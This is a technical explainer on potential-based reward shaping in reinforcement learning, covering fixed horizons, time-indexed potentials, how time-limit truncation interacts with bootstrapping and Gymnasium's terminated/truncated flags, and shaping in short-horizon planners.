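When episodes end only at goals or in crashes, the designer can list the end states in advance and give them a potential of 0. The designer can't do this with a fixed horizon, because the agent's policy determines which state it is in at step N. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) therefore warns that maximising the shaped return over a finite horizon is not the same as maximising the original return.

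In the Last Moment problem, a sensible potential can change which policy is best. B is a trap, so a designer might give it a potential of −5 and leave A at 0. If these potentials still apply at the end, shaping subtracts 5 from the return of an agent that finishes in B. Jumping on the last step is then worth 1 − 5 = −4, so the best policy is never to jump. The same happens with any potential for B below −1.

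### The shaping theorem for N steps

The theorem for a fixed horizon allows the potential to change from step to step. Let Φ_t(s) be the potential of state s after t steps, for t from 0 to N. The shaping reward for moving from s at time t to s′ at time t + 1 is

F_t(s, s′) = γΦ_{t+1}(s′) − Φ_t(s).

If the last potential Φ_N has the same value C in all states, shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged. For every policy, every state and every time,

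V′_t(s) = V_t(s) − Φ_t(s) + γ^{N−t}C,

and the same relation holds between Q′_t(s, a) and Q_t(s, a).

The proof is itself a backward induction. At time N, no rewards remain, so V′_N and V_N are both 0. The formula holds because −Φ_N(s) + C = −C + C = 0. Now suppose it holds at time t + 1. Then

Q′_t(s, a) = E[R + γΦ_{t+1}(s′) − Φ_t(s) + γV′_{t+1}(s′)]

= E[R + γΦ_{t+1}(s′) − Φ_t(s) + γV_{t+1}(s′) − γΦ_{t+1}(s′) + γ^{N−t}C]

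= Q_t(s, a) − Φ_t(s) + γ^{N−t}C.

Averaging over the policy's actions gives the formula for V′_t, which completes the step. The difference between Q′ and Q does not depend on a, so the actions keep their ranking in every state at every time.

The proof uses the condition that Φ_N is constant only in its first line, and it doesn't restrict the earlier potentials. If Φ_N differed between states, the first line would fail, and the error would carry back through all the earlier steps as the end-state term. C = 0 is the simplest choice, and it remains safe if the task can also end early, for example at a goal.

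*Reward Shaping* (2023), a set of online notes on control theory, proves the theorem with costs instead of rewards and gives the last state a cost of its own. Φ_N can then be any function of the state, but the notes subtract Φ_N(s_N) from the final cost, which cancels what the previous step added. This has the same effect as setting the last potential to 0. One formula in the notes discounts the final cost by one step too many, so a programmer who copied it would leave a remainder of (1 − γ)γ^N Φ_N(s_N). The recursion used in the proof has the right discount.

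According to the notes, Porteus had proved a similar result for fixed potentials in 1975, under the name "transformation method", and Devlin and Kudenko added potentials that vary with time in 2012.

The same freedom makes it hard to infer an agent's reward from its behaviour. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) studies agents that also get a bonus for acting randomly. Over a finite horizon, any function of time and state that equals the final reward at the end yields a reward function that makes the observed policy optimal. Two such functions differ by a time-indexed potential that is 0 at the horizon, so observing the agent cannot distinguish the rewards built from them.

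### Potentials that change during learning

*Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) instead deals with programs that improve their potential while the agent learns, as many do. Researchers had assumed that the agent could not converge on a policy until the potential had converged. Devlin and Kudenko proved that it can, provided each state's potential is the one in force when the agent arrives there. Their shaping reward has the same form as F_t above, except that t counts time in training, not steps within an episode. Their proof sums the shaping rewards over an infinite sequence, so it has no last state and no condition on one. They also describe the 1999 result as covering finite horizons, without mentioning the end potential. Bahrpeyma supplies the condition on the end potential and adds that the guarantee applies to a process whose state includes the time.

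Their experiments could not have revealed the gap. In the first, an agent had to find a 41-step route through a maze, and each state got a new random potential between 0 and 50 whenever the agent entered it. All the shaped agents learned the route, though more slowly than the unshaped ones. If the goal also received a random potential, that potential averaged 25 whatever the agent did, which favours no route over another when there is no discounting.

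The second experiment used the coordination game that Grześ later turned into a counterexample. One of the potential functions gave the bad state x₅ a potential between 35 and 50, and all other states potentials between 0 and 15. If the game had stopped after two steps with these potentials still applied, x₅ would have been worth about −10 + 0.99 × 42.5 = 32 on average, and the best state, x₄, only about 10 + 0.99 × 7.5 = 17. Yet the agents never settled on x₅, probably because play continued and agents that reached x₅ lost its potential on the next step. The paper reports 15,000 action choices in 500 episodes, or 30 per episode.

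Grześ uses the 2012 result to justify setting a state's potential to zero only in episodes that end in that state. The finite-horizon theorem justifies this more directly if we take Φ_t = Φ for every step t before N and Φ_N = 0.

Devlin and Kudenko also proved that no choice of starting Q-values can reproduce a potential that changes during training, because the changes are not known in advance. Their result does not apply to a schedule fixed in advance, like the one just described. If the agent keeps a separate table for each time step, Φ_t is a fixed potential over pairs of state and time, and Wiewiora's equivalence holds again.

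### Two rewards for the same transition

Setting the potential to 0 at step N restores the best policy, but it makes the reward depend on the time step. Forbes and colleagues point out that such a potential is a function of time, even if the designer wrote it as a function of the state alone.

Take the Last Moment problem again with T = 4 and γ = 1, this time with Φ(A) = 0 and a misleading Φ(B) = 5. An agent that jumps at once receives these rewards:

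| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Shaped, end potential kept | 6 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 3 |
| Shaped, end potential zeroed | 6 | −1 | −1 | −6 | −2 |

In the last row, staying in B has a reward of −1 on steps 2 and 3 but −6 on step 4, even though the state, action and next state are the same each time. The reward for jumping also varies, from 6 on an early step to 1 on the last. The shaped task is therefore a Markov decision process only if the time is part of the state, and an agent whose input leaves out the time cannot predict which reward it will get.

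Leaving out the time also limits which policies the agent can follow. An agent that cannot observe the time has to treat A the same way on every step, so unless it chooses randomly, it can only stay throughout or jump at once.

| Policy | Task return | End potential kept | End potential zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay throughout | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Jump at once | −2 | 3 | −2 |
| Stay three times, then jump | 1 | 6 | 1 |

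Keeping the end potential makes jumping at once score higher than staying, so an agent restricted to these two choices picks the worse one. An agent that can observe the time still finds the right plan in this example, because every plan that jumps at some point gains the same 5. With Φ(B) = −5, as shown earlier, that agent would also choose the wrong plan.

If the end potential is zeroed, staying is again the better of the two fixed choices, but the best plan remains out of reach without a clock. Jumping at random does not help with four steps. (With two steps it does: tossing a coin each time earns 0.25 on average, a small exception to Pardo and colleagues' statement that staying is best whenever T is above 1.)

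The two rewards do surprisingly little extra harm to a tabular learner that bootstraps but has no clock. Under the zero rule, Wiewiora's equivalence also covers the last step, so the learner makes the same updates as an unshaped one that starts with Φ(s) added to its Q-values. The missing clock causes the same errors in both. The starting values can still mislead the learner, as happened with Müller and Kudenko's agents that kept returning to the cell where their time had run out.

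The problem is worse for a program that learns a model of the rewards. If its agent always jumps at once, the program records an average reward of −8/3 for a step in B, which is wrong for every step. If the agent switches to jumping later, the average changes even though the task has not.

If the potential shrinks to 0 as time runs out, no single step carries a large correction. With Φ_t(B) = 5(4 − t)/4, the potential of B falls from 5 to 0 in equal amounts. Each step spent staying in B then has a reward of −2.25, and jumping at once still gives a total of 4.75 − 3 × 2.25 = −2. The reward for jumping falls from 4.75 on the first step to 1 on the last, so the agent needs to know the time as much as before. But the hint is strongest early, while there is still time to use it.

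### Agents that see the clock

Policies that depend on the time left had long been standard in control theory when Harada, who later co-wrote the 1999 paper on the shaping theorem, argued for them in reinforcement learning in 1997. According to Pardo and colleagues, the field largely overlooked the point, as did the designers of its popular benchmarks. Pardo and colleagues tested the effect of adding the remaining time, scaled to run between −1 and 1, to the agent's input. None of their tests used potential-based shaping, so the results show the value of this input for the task itself.

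The confusion starts because, to an agent without a clock, a time limit seems to end the episode at random, with a probability that depends on the agent's own behaviour. If the agent stays in one state for all T steps, that state appears to end the episode with probability 1/T per step, but if the agent always leaves the state at once, the state appears never to end it.

In a small grid with goals worth 50 and 20, a penalty of 1 for each move and only three steps per episode, a Q-learning agent that could not observe the time remaining learned to move towards the nearer goal even when it was too far from both to reach either, incurring penalties for nothing. Most of its updates had bootstrapped from neighbouring cells, which spread the goals' value to cells from which it had no time to reach them. An agent with a separate table for each step stayed where it was. Pardo and colleagues note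 that the best policy in this grid does not depend on the time remaining, so the failure came entirely from the learning.

They then compared PPO agents that observed the remaining time with agents that didn't, on 19 simulated control tasks, mostly with limits of 1,000 steps, using ten runs for each. With γ = 0.99, the two often performed similarly at first, but the agents that didn't observe the time later stopped improving. As they got better at staying upright, more of their episodes reached the time limit, and seemingly identical states gave different returns. With γ = 1, these agents often became drastically worse during training, because rewards far in the future then counted in full and the returns from such states differed much more.

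The clearest change in behaviour came from Hopper, a one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward. With a limit of 300 steps, the agent that could observe the time learned to throw itself forward just before the end. It would have fallen over afterwards, but rewards after the limit didn't count. The agent that couldn't observe the time did not learn this, and with γ = 1 it actively stayed in place and collected the bonus for remaining upright.

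These results date from 2017 and 2018 and concern one algorithm. The paper also lists reasons why agents that cannot see the time often do reasonably well: the time limit may be so long that they rarely reach it, the discount factor may hide most of the conflict, or something in the input, such as the distance covered, may reveal the time. None of these can be relied on if a large last-step correction is added. When rewards depend on time, the usual solution is still to include the time in the input. *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026), for example, rewards a system for being in the required region at the required time, and gives the current time to both the policy and the value estimate.

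The clock does give the agent more to learn. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* bounds the number of samples needed by a planner that uses them to estimate a model. The bound grows with the fourth power of the horizon for finite-horizon tasks, and with the third power of 1/(1 − γ) for discounted tasks that never end. The extra factor arises because the finite-horizon task may behave differently on every step.

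When only the shaping depends on time, the agent can avoid much of this extra work by using one recorded transition to update its estimates for many different times. The program must recompute the shaping reward for each time, which it can do exactly because the designer knows Φ_t.

### A trading game with a known solution

Ideally, a time-indexed potential would be the exact optimal value function, but this is rarely available. Wong and Campajola (2026), in *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough*, tested this ideal case in a financial game whose mathematical solution was already known. A PPO agent plays a broker who decides how fast to trade on the open market while taking orders from clients, one of whom has private information about the price. The game lasts 5,000 steps without discounting, and the agent's input includes the fraction of time remaining.

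They computed the optimal value V\*_k for each step k by backward induction and used it as the potential. It is 0 in every state at the horizon, because no reward remains there. (The penalty for stock left over at the end is already spread over the rewards of the individual steps.) The condition on Φ_N therefore holds without any special rule for the last step. The expected shaped reward of trading at speed ν in state x is

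χ_k(ν − K_k x)²,

where K_k x is the optimal speed at step k and χ_k is a negative number. The best action gets 0 on average, as it always does when the potential equals V\*, and every other action gets less, in proportion to the square of the error.

Wong and Campajola trained ten policies for four million steps each, five with the original reward and five with the shaped one. Each shaped policy had an unshaped partner with the same initial network and market data. Shaping raised the average payoff by 1.57, with a 95% confidence interval from −5.00 to 8.14. It reduced the typical error in trading speed by 1.76, with an interval from −4.50 to 8.02. Both measures improved in three of the five pairs.

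With so few pairs, these intervals are compatible with a large benefit or a large loss. Even the average gain would leave the agents far from optimal, because unshaped agents of this type earned −7.06 on average in the same version of the game, against 0.13 for the optimal policy. The network was large enough to approximate the optimal speeds, since it did so when Wong and Campajola trained it on them directly.

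Noise may be one reason for the weak effect. The shaped reward is right on average, but the potential of the next state also moves with the market, and the standard deviation of the reward per step rose by about 75%. PPO was also sensitive to the scale of the rewards, and multiplying the original ones by 100 lowered the payoff in all five runs. The learner's value estimates were poor as well. In a test on the unshaped agents, the estimate was higher for the better of two nearby actions in only 51.7% of 120 comparisons, barely above chance. An agent shaped with V\* still needs such estimates during training, because while it acts badly it has future losses to predict.

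## Time limits imposed only for training

A robot learning to walk in a simulator usually gets a few hundred or a thousand time steps before the program resets it, but the designer wants it to keep walking past this limit. The learner therefore has to estimate the rewards beyond the limit, and the right potential for the last state depends on whether it includes that estimate.

### Bootstrapping at the cut-off

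Pardo and colleagues split the value of a state at time t into the rewards up to the limit T and the value of the state in which the episode stops:

v(s) = E[G_{t:T} + γ^{T−t} v(s_T)],

where G_{t:T} is the discounted sum of the rewards from step t to the limit. The agent collects this sum itself, but v(s_T) has to come from the learner's own estimate. For a learner that updates after each step, the target is therefore

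- r, if the task itself ended
- r + γv(s′), in all other cases, including a time limit.

They call this *partial-episode bootstrapping*. A learner without it uses r alone as its target whenever time runs out. Suppose the agent in the corridor steps from cell 3 to cell 4 on the last step. The estimate for cell 3 should move towards 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, but this learner moves it towards 0. If a quarter of the agent's steps from cell 3 to cell 4 end this way, the estimate settles around 0.675.

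This learner ignores rewards that would have come after the time limit. Under a fixed horizon, agents without a clock make the opposite mistake by counting rewards that they have no time to reach.

In the grid with goals worth 50 and 20, an agent trained on three-step episodes with partial-episode bootstrapping learns to head for the better goal from every cell, even those more than three steps away. It can do this because episodes start in random cells and each one spreads the goal's value to cells a little farther from the goal.

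### Hopping for two hours

Pardo and colleagues then trained Hopper and a two-legged robot, Walker, with PPO in episodes of 300 steps and tested them for up to a million steps, with ten runs per method. Agents with partial-episode bootstrapping did much better than agents that treated the time limit as a terminal state, even when those agents trained with a limit of 1,000 steps. The test score was the discounted sum of rewards with γ = 0.99, so it mostly reflects the first few hundred steps. But they report that a Hopper agent trained in episodes of only 200 steps could hop for at least a million steps, or two hours of simulated time.

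The gap was also very large in a task without any terminal state. The agent controls a ball and uses it to push a cube to a target. When the cube gets there, the agent receives a reward of 1 and has to push the cube to a new target. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough for one target, and test episodes lasted 1,000. An agent that learns nothing about rewards after step 50 has little incentive to reach the first target with the ball and the cube well placed for the next one.

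Pardo and colleagues also tested partial-episode bootstrapping with *experience replay*, in which the learner stores past steps in a buffer and learns from random samples of them. Zhang and Sutton had found in 2017 that a large buffer can badly slow learning. Pardo and colleagues reproduced this in a grid with a limit of 200 steps, averaging over 30 runs. When they added partial-episode bootstrapping, learning became much faster and the size of the buffer hardly mattered. Their explanation is that the states in which time runs out change as the agent improves, so a large buffer keeps supplying the learner with endings that no longer happen.

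None of these experiments used potential-based shaping. They also depend on a reasonable estimate of the last state's value, which the learner can get only if other episodes continue from that state. For this reason, Pardo and colleagues recommend varying the starting states.

### From one flag to two

Old versions of Gym recorded whether a time limit had ended the episode, but in a separate dictionary of extra information. The Farama Foundation found that many programmers didn't know about this record. In July 2022, the foundation checked the top four Google results for "DQN tutorial" (DQN is Q-learning with a neural network), and only the one from TensorFlow Agents handled time limits correctly. In that library, the environment returns a discount factor for the next state instead of an end flag.

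Gym's developers considered copying this, or giving `done` more than two possible values. They decided against both partly because old code would have kept running without an error, so nobody would have noticed that it needed fixing. With two flags, the old code breaks. The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* gives the change to the learning target:

```
vf_target = rew + gamma * (1 - done) * vf_next_state        # wrong
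vf_target = rew + gamma * (1 - terminated) * vf_next_state  # right
```

Most time limits in Gymnasium come from `TimeLimit`, a wrapper around the environment defined in the Farama Foundation's *Source code for gymnasium.wrappers.common*. It counts steps and sets `truncated` to true when the episode reaches the limit, but it never changes `terminated`. If the pole in Cart Pole falls on step 500, the limit, both flags are true and the learner should not bootstrap.

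This layer is unsuitable for a fixed horizon that is part of the task. Gymnasium's guide treats such an ending as termination, so the environment itself must set `terminated` and show the agent the time remaining.

Training libraries now make the same distinction. In Stable Baselines3 (2026), the code for PPO and a related method adds γ times the critic's estimate of the value of the last state to the last reward if time ran out (*Source code for stable_baselines3.common.on_policy_algorithm*). *rl-triton* (2026), a library that does these calculations quickly on graphics processors, uses a next-state value of 0 after termination. After truncation, it uses a value supplied by the caller, because the next value in memory already belongs to the next episode.

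### Keeping or zeroing the potential

With shaping, the critic learns V′ = V − Φ instead of V. Suppose a time limit stops the episode at s_T. If the program keeps the potential at s_T, the last reward contains γΦ(s_T), and bootstrapping adds γ(V(s_T) − Φ(s_T)). The potential cancels and γV(s_T) remains, as it should. If the program changes only the reward term or only the bootstrap term, the potential no longer cancels.

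Take a last step with r = 0, γ = 0.9, Φ(s_{T−1}) = 7, Φ(s_T) = 8 and V(s_T) = 10. The critic's estimate for s_T, if correct, is 10 − 8 = 2. Without shaping, the right target for s_{T−1} would be 0.9 × 10 = 9. To compare the shaped targets with this, add back Φ(s_{T−1}) = 7:

| Φ(s_T) | Bootstrap? | Shaped target | After adding 7 | General form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kept | yes | 7.2 − 7 + 1.8 = 2 | 9 | r + γV(s_T) |
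| zeroed | yes | 0 − 7 + 1.8 = −5.2 | 1.8 | r + γ(V(s_T) − Φ(s_T)) |
| kept | no | 7.2 − 7 = 0.2 | 7.2 | r + γΦ(s_T) |
| zeroed | no | 0 − 7 = −7 | 0 | r |

These targets follow from V′ = V − Φ and the rule for partial-episode bootstrapping. If the task would have continued, only the target that both keeps the potential and bootstraps gives the right value.

Zeroing the potential while bootstrapping adds an error of −γΦ(s_T) to the target, so it penalizes last states with higher potentials more. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent could finish in either of two states, one with a value of 10 and a potential of 8, the other with a value of 4 and a potential of 1. The correct targets are 9 and 3.6, but zeroing the potential changes them to 1.8 and 2.7, which makes the worse state look better. If Φ were a perfect estimate of V, every last state would contribute zero to the target.

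Negative potentials turn this penalty into a bonus for running out of time far from the goal, like the bonus for crashing under the zero rule.

If the learner keeps the potential but doesn't bootstrap, Φ(s_T) replaces the missing value. In this example the result is 7.2, which is close to correct because the potential of 8 is close to the value of 10. With a misleading potential, the error could be arbitrarily large. Setting the potential to zero without bootstrapping gives 0, which is correct only if nothing after the time limit counts.

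A simple rule for code is to multiply the next potential and the next value by the same factor:

```
alive = 1 - terminated
F = gamma * alive * potential(s_next) - potential(s)
target = r + F + gamma * alive * value(s_next)
```

For a fixed horizon, `terminated` is true at the end, both terms vanish, and the last row of the table applies.

Keeping the potential makes the target fairly accurate even when the critic is untrained. If the critic predicts 0 everywhere, the target is 7.2 instead of 9, whereas without shaping it would be 0.

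### Resets that spoil the last potential

Many programs run several environments at once and reset each one as soon as its episode ends. The observation returned with the last reward may then be the first observation of the next episode. Stable Baselines3 stores the real last observation separately and bootstraps from that. Shaping code also has to use the real last observation to compute Φ. If it uses the new observation instead, and starting states have a potential of 0, it unintentionally sets the potential at the cut-off to 0.

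Gymnasium's own automatic reset has worked differently since version 1.0. It returns the real last observation. The following step ignores the agent's action, resets the environment and returns a reward of 0. Shaping code outside this layer must skip that step. Otherwise the agent gets a shaping reward of γΦ(new start) − Φ(s_T) for a move it never made.

The safest place for the shaping code is therefore inside the reset layer, where it sees only real transitions.

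PPO also pauses data collection to update the policy after a set number of steps, often in the middle of an episode. *rl-triton* treats the end of such a batch separately from both kinds of ending. The episode continues in the next batch, so the potential is not set to zero there either.

A harder case is a robot that leaves its permitted area, which Gymnasium's guide lists as an example of truncation. The robot never acts from a state outside the area, so the critic gets no data about what would follow. If the critic's estimate there stays near 0, the target is about r + γΦ(s_T), and the value assigned to leaving depends on the designer's potential. The robot can also choose to end the episode this way, whereas it cannot bring a time limit forward. If leaving is a failure, it is safer to count it as termination and set the potential to 0.

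### How the error spreads to other states

One might expect a mistake on one step in a thousand to do little harm. But a learner without a clock has only one estimate per state, and it passes errors on to other states each time it bootstraps. To see how much this matters, suppose the limit cuts off a share p of all steps, spread evenly over the states. For a limit of T steps that the agent always reaches, p is 1/T. Let W(s) be the learner's estimate plus Φ(s), which should equal V(s). Averaging the ordinary target and the target at the cut-off gives, for a step from s to s′:

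| Φ(s_T) | Bootstrap? | What the learner converges to |
|---|---|---|
| kept | yes | W(s) = r + γW(s′) |
| zeroed | yes | W(s) = r − pγΦ(s′) + γW(s′) |
| kept | no | W(s) = r + γ[(1 − p)W(s′) + pΦ(s′)] |
| zeroed | no | W(s) = r + (1 − p)γW(s′) |

Setting the potential to zero at the time limit while still bootstrapping works like subtracting pγΦ(s′) from the reward on every step, where p is the probability that the step reaches the limit. With γ = 0.99 and a limit of 1,000 steps, this lowers the return of an agent that stays in states with potential Φ by about 0.1Φ. This can change which policy looks best, since the penalty is largest in the states the designer wanted the agent to visit.

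If the learner does not bootstrap and the potential is set to zero, it behaves as if the discount factor were (1 − p)γ. Shaping then has no effect on W, but the agent becomes more short-sighted. With γ = 0.99 and a limit of 50 steps, the effective discount factor is about 0.97, and a reward 100 steps away is multiplied by 0.05 instead of 0.37. This probably partly explains why agents without partial-episode bootstrapping did so badly at pushing the cube. In practice, cut-offs are not spread evenly, so these formulas show only the general size of the effect.

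### The advice to zero the potential wherever an episode stops

Grześ recommends setting the potential to 0 in whatever state a training episode ends, and explicitly includes episodes that stop after a fixed number of steps. This seems to contradict the table above, where zeroing the potential is never right for a task that continues after the cutoff.

The two differ only in which return the agent should maximise. Grześ works with finite horizons, in which the value of the last state is 0 whether the agent has reached a goal or run out of time. The aim is the best return up to the cut-off, so the correct target at the cut-off is r. If the policy should be good beyond the cut-off, the last state has a value, and its potential should stay.

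In *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, Canonaco and colleagues also set Φ to 0 at the cut-off, for a proof about policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly using the returns it gets. These methods often subtract a baseline, a number that depends only on the state, to make the returns less noisy. If Φ is 0 at the cut-off, the shaped return from step t is the unshaped return minus Φ(s_t), so shaping has the same effect as subtracting a baseline. The return again includes only rewards up to the cut-off.

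Following Grześ's advice in a modern library can easily go wrong. Suppose a programmer sets Φ to 0 whenever `terminated` or `truncated` is true and trains with Stable Baselines3. The library still adds γV′(s_T) after a timeout, and this combination penalizes promising states. The target in the example becomes 1.8. The program runs without an error because the shaping code and the library each work as intended.

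*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* and *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* state the advice more briefly, saying that the potential must be 0 in terminal states. This wording does not settle what to do at a time limit, because whether the last state counts as terminal depends on whether the learner bootstraps from it. If the learner does, that state should keep its potential instead of having it set to 0.

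### Without bootstrapping, seen from the start

Some methods never bootstrap and score a policy by the returns of complete episodes. If such a method keeps Φ at the cut-off, the shaped return contains the end-state term γ^T Φ(s_T). Between two policies whose episodes all last T steps, this term can differ by at most

γ^T × (highest Φ − lowest Φ).

If the policies' own returns up to the limit differ by more than that, shaping cannot reverse their order. The factor γ^T depends heavily on the discount factor:

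| | T = 100 | T = 324 | T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.00004 |
| γ = 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.37 |

These figures hold only from the start of the episode. With ten steps left and γ = 0.99, the factor is already 0.90.

Nor do they apply to a bootstrapping learner without a clock that simply fails to bootstrap at the limit. According to the formula for W, if V and Φ are roughly the same wherever the agent goes, the potential gets a weight of

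γp/(1 − γ(1 − p))

in every estimate. For γ = 0.99 and T = 1,000 this is 0.09, about 2,000 times the figure in the table. A long time limit therefore protects this learner much less than γ^T suggests.

### How long an episode has to be

Canonaco and colleagues turn the argument around and ask how long an episode must be for the shaped, cut-off task to rank policies as the endless task does. Let rewards lie between 0 and R_max and potentials between 0 and Φ_max. Stopping at step H distorts a comparison in two ways. The end-state terms can differ by γ^H Φ_max, and the missing rewards can differ by γ^H R_max/(1 − γ). If one policy is better than another by Δ in the endless task, it stays ahead as long as

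γ^H (Φ_max + R_max/(1 − γ)) < Δ.

To preserve the whole ranking, Δ has to be the smallest gap between any two policies of different value, but if only the best policy has to be preserved, Δ can be the gap between the best and the second best.

With γ = 0.99, rewards of at most 1, potentials of at most 100 and a gap of 1, the episode needs at least 528 steps. It would need 459 even without shaping, because the time limit cuts off later rewards, so the potential adds only 69. With γ = 0.999, potentials of up to 1,000 and the same gap, the episode needs about 7,600 steps.

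The bound has limited practical use because a designer rarely knows the gap before solving the task. It also makes sense only for deterministic policies. A stochastic policy can come arbitrarily close to the best one by taking a wrong action very rarely, so there is no second-best policy and no episode is long enough. A similar difficulty arises when the agent can observe the time step. A policy that differs from the best one only on the last step loses very little as measured from the start, and this loss shrinks with H exactly as fast as the end-state term does, so the potential can still change the last action however long the episode is.

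For tasks with a goal, shaping provably preserves the ranking of all policies that reach the goal within H steps, even without a correction for the end-state term. A faster policy gets both the goal's reward and the goal's potential earlier, so the two favour the same policies.

The proof assumes that the potential is highest at the goal, but the theorem doesn't state this condition. The condition excludes the zero rule in most cases where potentials are positive. Suppose cell 4 of the corridor has a potential of 2, the goal has 0, and an agent in cell 3 has three steps left. With γ = 0.9, walking to the goal earns 0.9 and ends the episode. Moving to cell 4, back to cell 3 and to cell 4 again earns an end-state term of 0.9³ × 2 = 1.46, so wandering earns more. If the goal also has a potential of 2, walking there earns 0.9 + 0.81 × 2 = 2.52, which is more than wandering earns.

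The assumption even excludes V\* as a potential, since the value of a terminal goal is 0. A learner that bootstraps at the time limit avoids the problem and can safely set the potential to 0 at the goal.

### What the experiments on finite horizons tested

Canonaco and colleagues use a planning algorithm to solve a simplified version of each task exactly. The potential of each real state is the value of the matching simplified state. An earlier method by Cipollone and colleagues (2023) also used such potentials, but trained a second learner alongside the shaped one to avoid the bias from the end-state term, which doubled the computation.

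The test environment was a grid of eight rooms, and the simplified task kept only the rooms and the connections between them. Episodes lasted at most 70 steps, γ was 0.98, and each run lasted 300,000 steps. Over ten runs, Q-learning with plain shaping did better than the method with two learners. The paper attributes this to the absence of any bias in tasks with a goal.

But γ⁷⁰ is about 0.24 here, so the end-state term was not small. It probably did no harm because a potential that rises towards the goal rewards the agent for ending near it. The experiment cannot separate this effect from other differences between the two methods, because no version sets the potential to 0 at the limit or bootstraps differently.

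They also trained agents on three Atari games for 50 million steps each, again with ten runs. The shaped agents used simple networks that read the console's 128 bytes of memory. They compared these agents with ones that used the same networks without shaping, and with ones that used image-processing networks to learn from the screen.

| Game | States in the simplified task | Result with shaping |
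|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 177 | Learned faster than without shaping, but finished below the image network |
| Q\*Bert | 1,172,830 | Matched the image network with about a quarter of the experience |
| Venture | 106,929 | Finished far ahead of both |

These results show that a good hint can be very valuable, especially in Venture, where rewards are rarest. They provide little evidence about time limits, because the added rewards were not pure potential differences. In Q\*Bert, the program replaced a shaping reward of exactly 0 with 0.1, since otherwise the best moves would have earned nothing extra. In Venture, it multiplied the shaping rewards by 1,000 and gave none when the agent stood still. A step that converted the colours of all levels to one scheme also helped the Q\*Bert agent. In both games the shaping could have changed the best policy even in an endless task, which Canonaco and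 colleagues accept in exchange for better scores.

### When there is no reliable estimate to bootstrap from

Treating a timeout as a failure also distorts the evaluation of trained policies. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (2026) describes this problem for robots that handle objects. If an operator stops an attempt that was going well, a naive evaluation marks every state in it as leading to failure and underestimates the policy. The remedy is a two-pass evaluation, in which the first pass estimates values from part of the recorded data and the second uses these estimates to label the states in which time ran out.

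*Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) takes a more direct route and lets episodes run on. To estimate the value of the first T steps, it continues to a later limit T_ext. If no reward is larger than r_max in size, the missing part of each return is then at most

γ^{T_ext − T} r_max/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99 and r_max = 1, an extra 459 steps bring this below 1, and an extra 688 bring it below 0.1. The method needs no value estimate, but the extra steps take time, and with γ = 0.999 getting below 1 requires about 6,900 of them.

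A potential could make the extra run shorter. If the shaped return keeps Φ at the new limit, the missing term is V(s_T) − Φ(s_T) instead of V(s_T), discounted by the same factor. With a value of 10 and a potential of 8, the error before discounting falls from 10 to 2, the same reduction as about 160 extra steps would give at γ = 0.99. With a potential of 25, the error would be 15 in magnitude, which is worse than using no potential.

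## Keeping a non-zero end potential on purpose

When training stops at a time limit, the potential of the last state can stand in for a value that the learner has not yet estimated. Planners have a similar cut-off before every move because they can compute the consequences of their actions only a few steps ahead. Some designers therefore keep the last state's potential in planners, and for related reasons in some learning algorithms, even though it can change the best policy.

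### A planner with a short horizon

A planning agent uses a model of the task to predict the next state and reward for each action. It compares all plans of H steps, takes the first action of the best one, and then plans again from the new state. The number of plans grows exponentially with H, so H usually has to be small.

Suppose an agent in cell 1 of the corridor plans two steps ahead. The goal is four steps away, so every plan earns 0 and the agent has no reason to go right. With γ = 0.9 and potentials of 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 for cells 1 to 4, shaping separates the plans:

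| Plan | Last cell | Task reward | End-state term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right | 3 | 0 | 0.81 × 0.4 = 0.324 |
| Left, right | 2 | 0 | 0.81 × 0.2 = 0.162 |
| Right, left | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Left, left | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The agent goes right. Two moves later it is in cell 3, and the goal is within reach of its plans.

If the program set the potential to 0 at the end of each plan, shaping would add the same −Φ(s₀) to all four plans. The planner computes each plan's full total before it moves, so this constant would not help it choose between them. A learner can still benefit from shaping with a constant total, because it acts on unfinished estimates that change after every step.

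*Potential-Based Reward Shaping for POMDPs* (Eck, Soh and colleagues, 2013) used shaping in this way for partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), tasks in which the agent cannot observe the state directly. The agent instead keeps a *belief*, a probability for each state it might be in, and the potential is a function of that belief. It can be the average potential of the possible states, a measure of how certain the agent is, or a ranking of beliefs in the order the agent should reach them.

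### Scoring the ends of plans

Game-playing programs have long used the same idea under another name. They search a tree of possible moves to a limited depth and add an estimate of how good the position is at each leaf, the point where the search stops. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2011), in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*, prove that this is equivalent to potential-based shaping. If L is the function that scores the leaves, and the planner uses L as its potential instead, the shaped return of an H-step plan is

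U + γ^H L(s_H) − L(s₀).

The first two terms are the score with leaf evaluation. The last term is the same for all plans from s₀, so both planners choose the same actions.

The ideal leaf score is V\*, with which a planner that calculates its averages exactly needs to look only one step ahead. If the potential is wrong by at most e in every state, the score of each first action is wrong by at most γ^H e, so the chosen action is at most

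2γ^H e

worse than the best one. An agent that plans again before every move can lose this much each time, for a discounted total of at most 2γ^H e/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.95 and e = 5, the bound for a single decision is 8.6 for three steps of lookahead, 2.1 for 30 and 0.1 for 90. Policy invariance therefore returns in the limit, as the horizon grows. Eck and colleagues proved a result of this kind in 2016, according to Grześ, who regards it as complementary to the zero rule. The bound also shows when shaping is worth having. A planner without shaping in effect uses a potential of 0, whose error is the largest value of V\*, so a potential improves the guarantee only if it is closer to V\* than 0 is. (An error that is the same at every leaf does no harm if all plans have the same length.)

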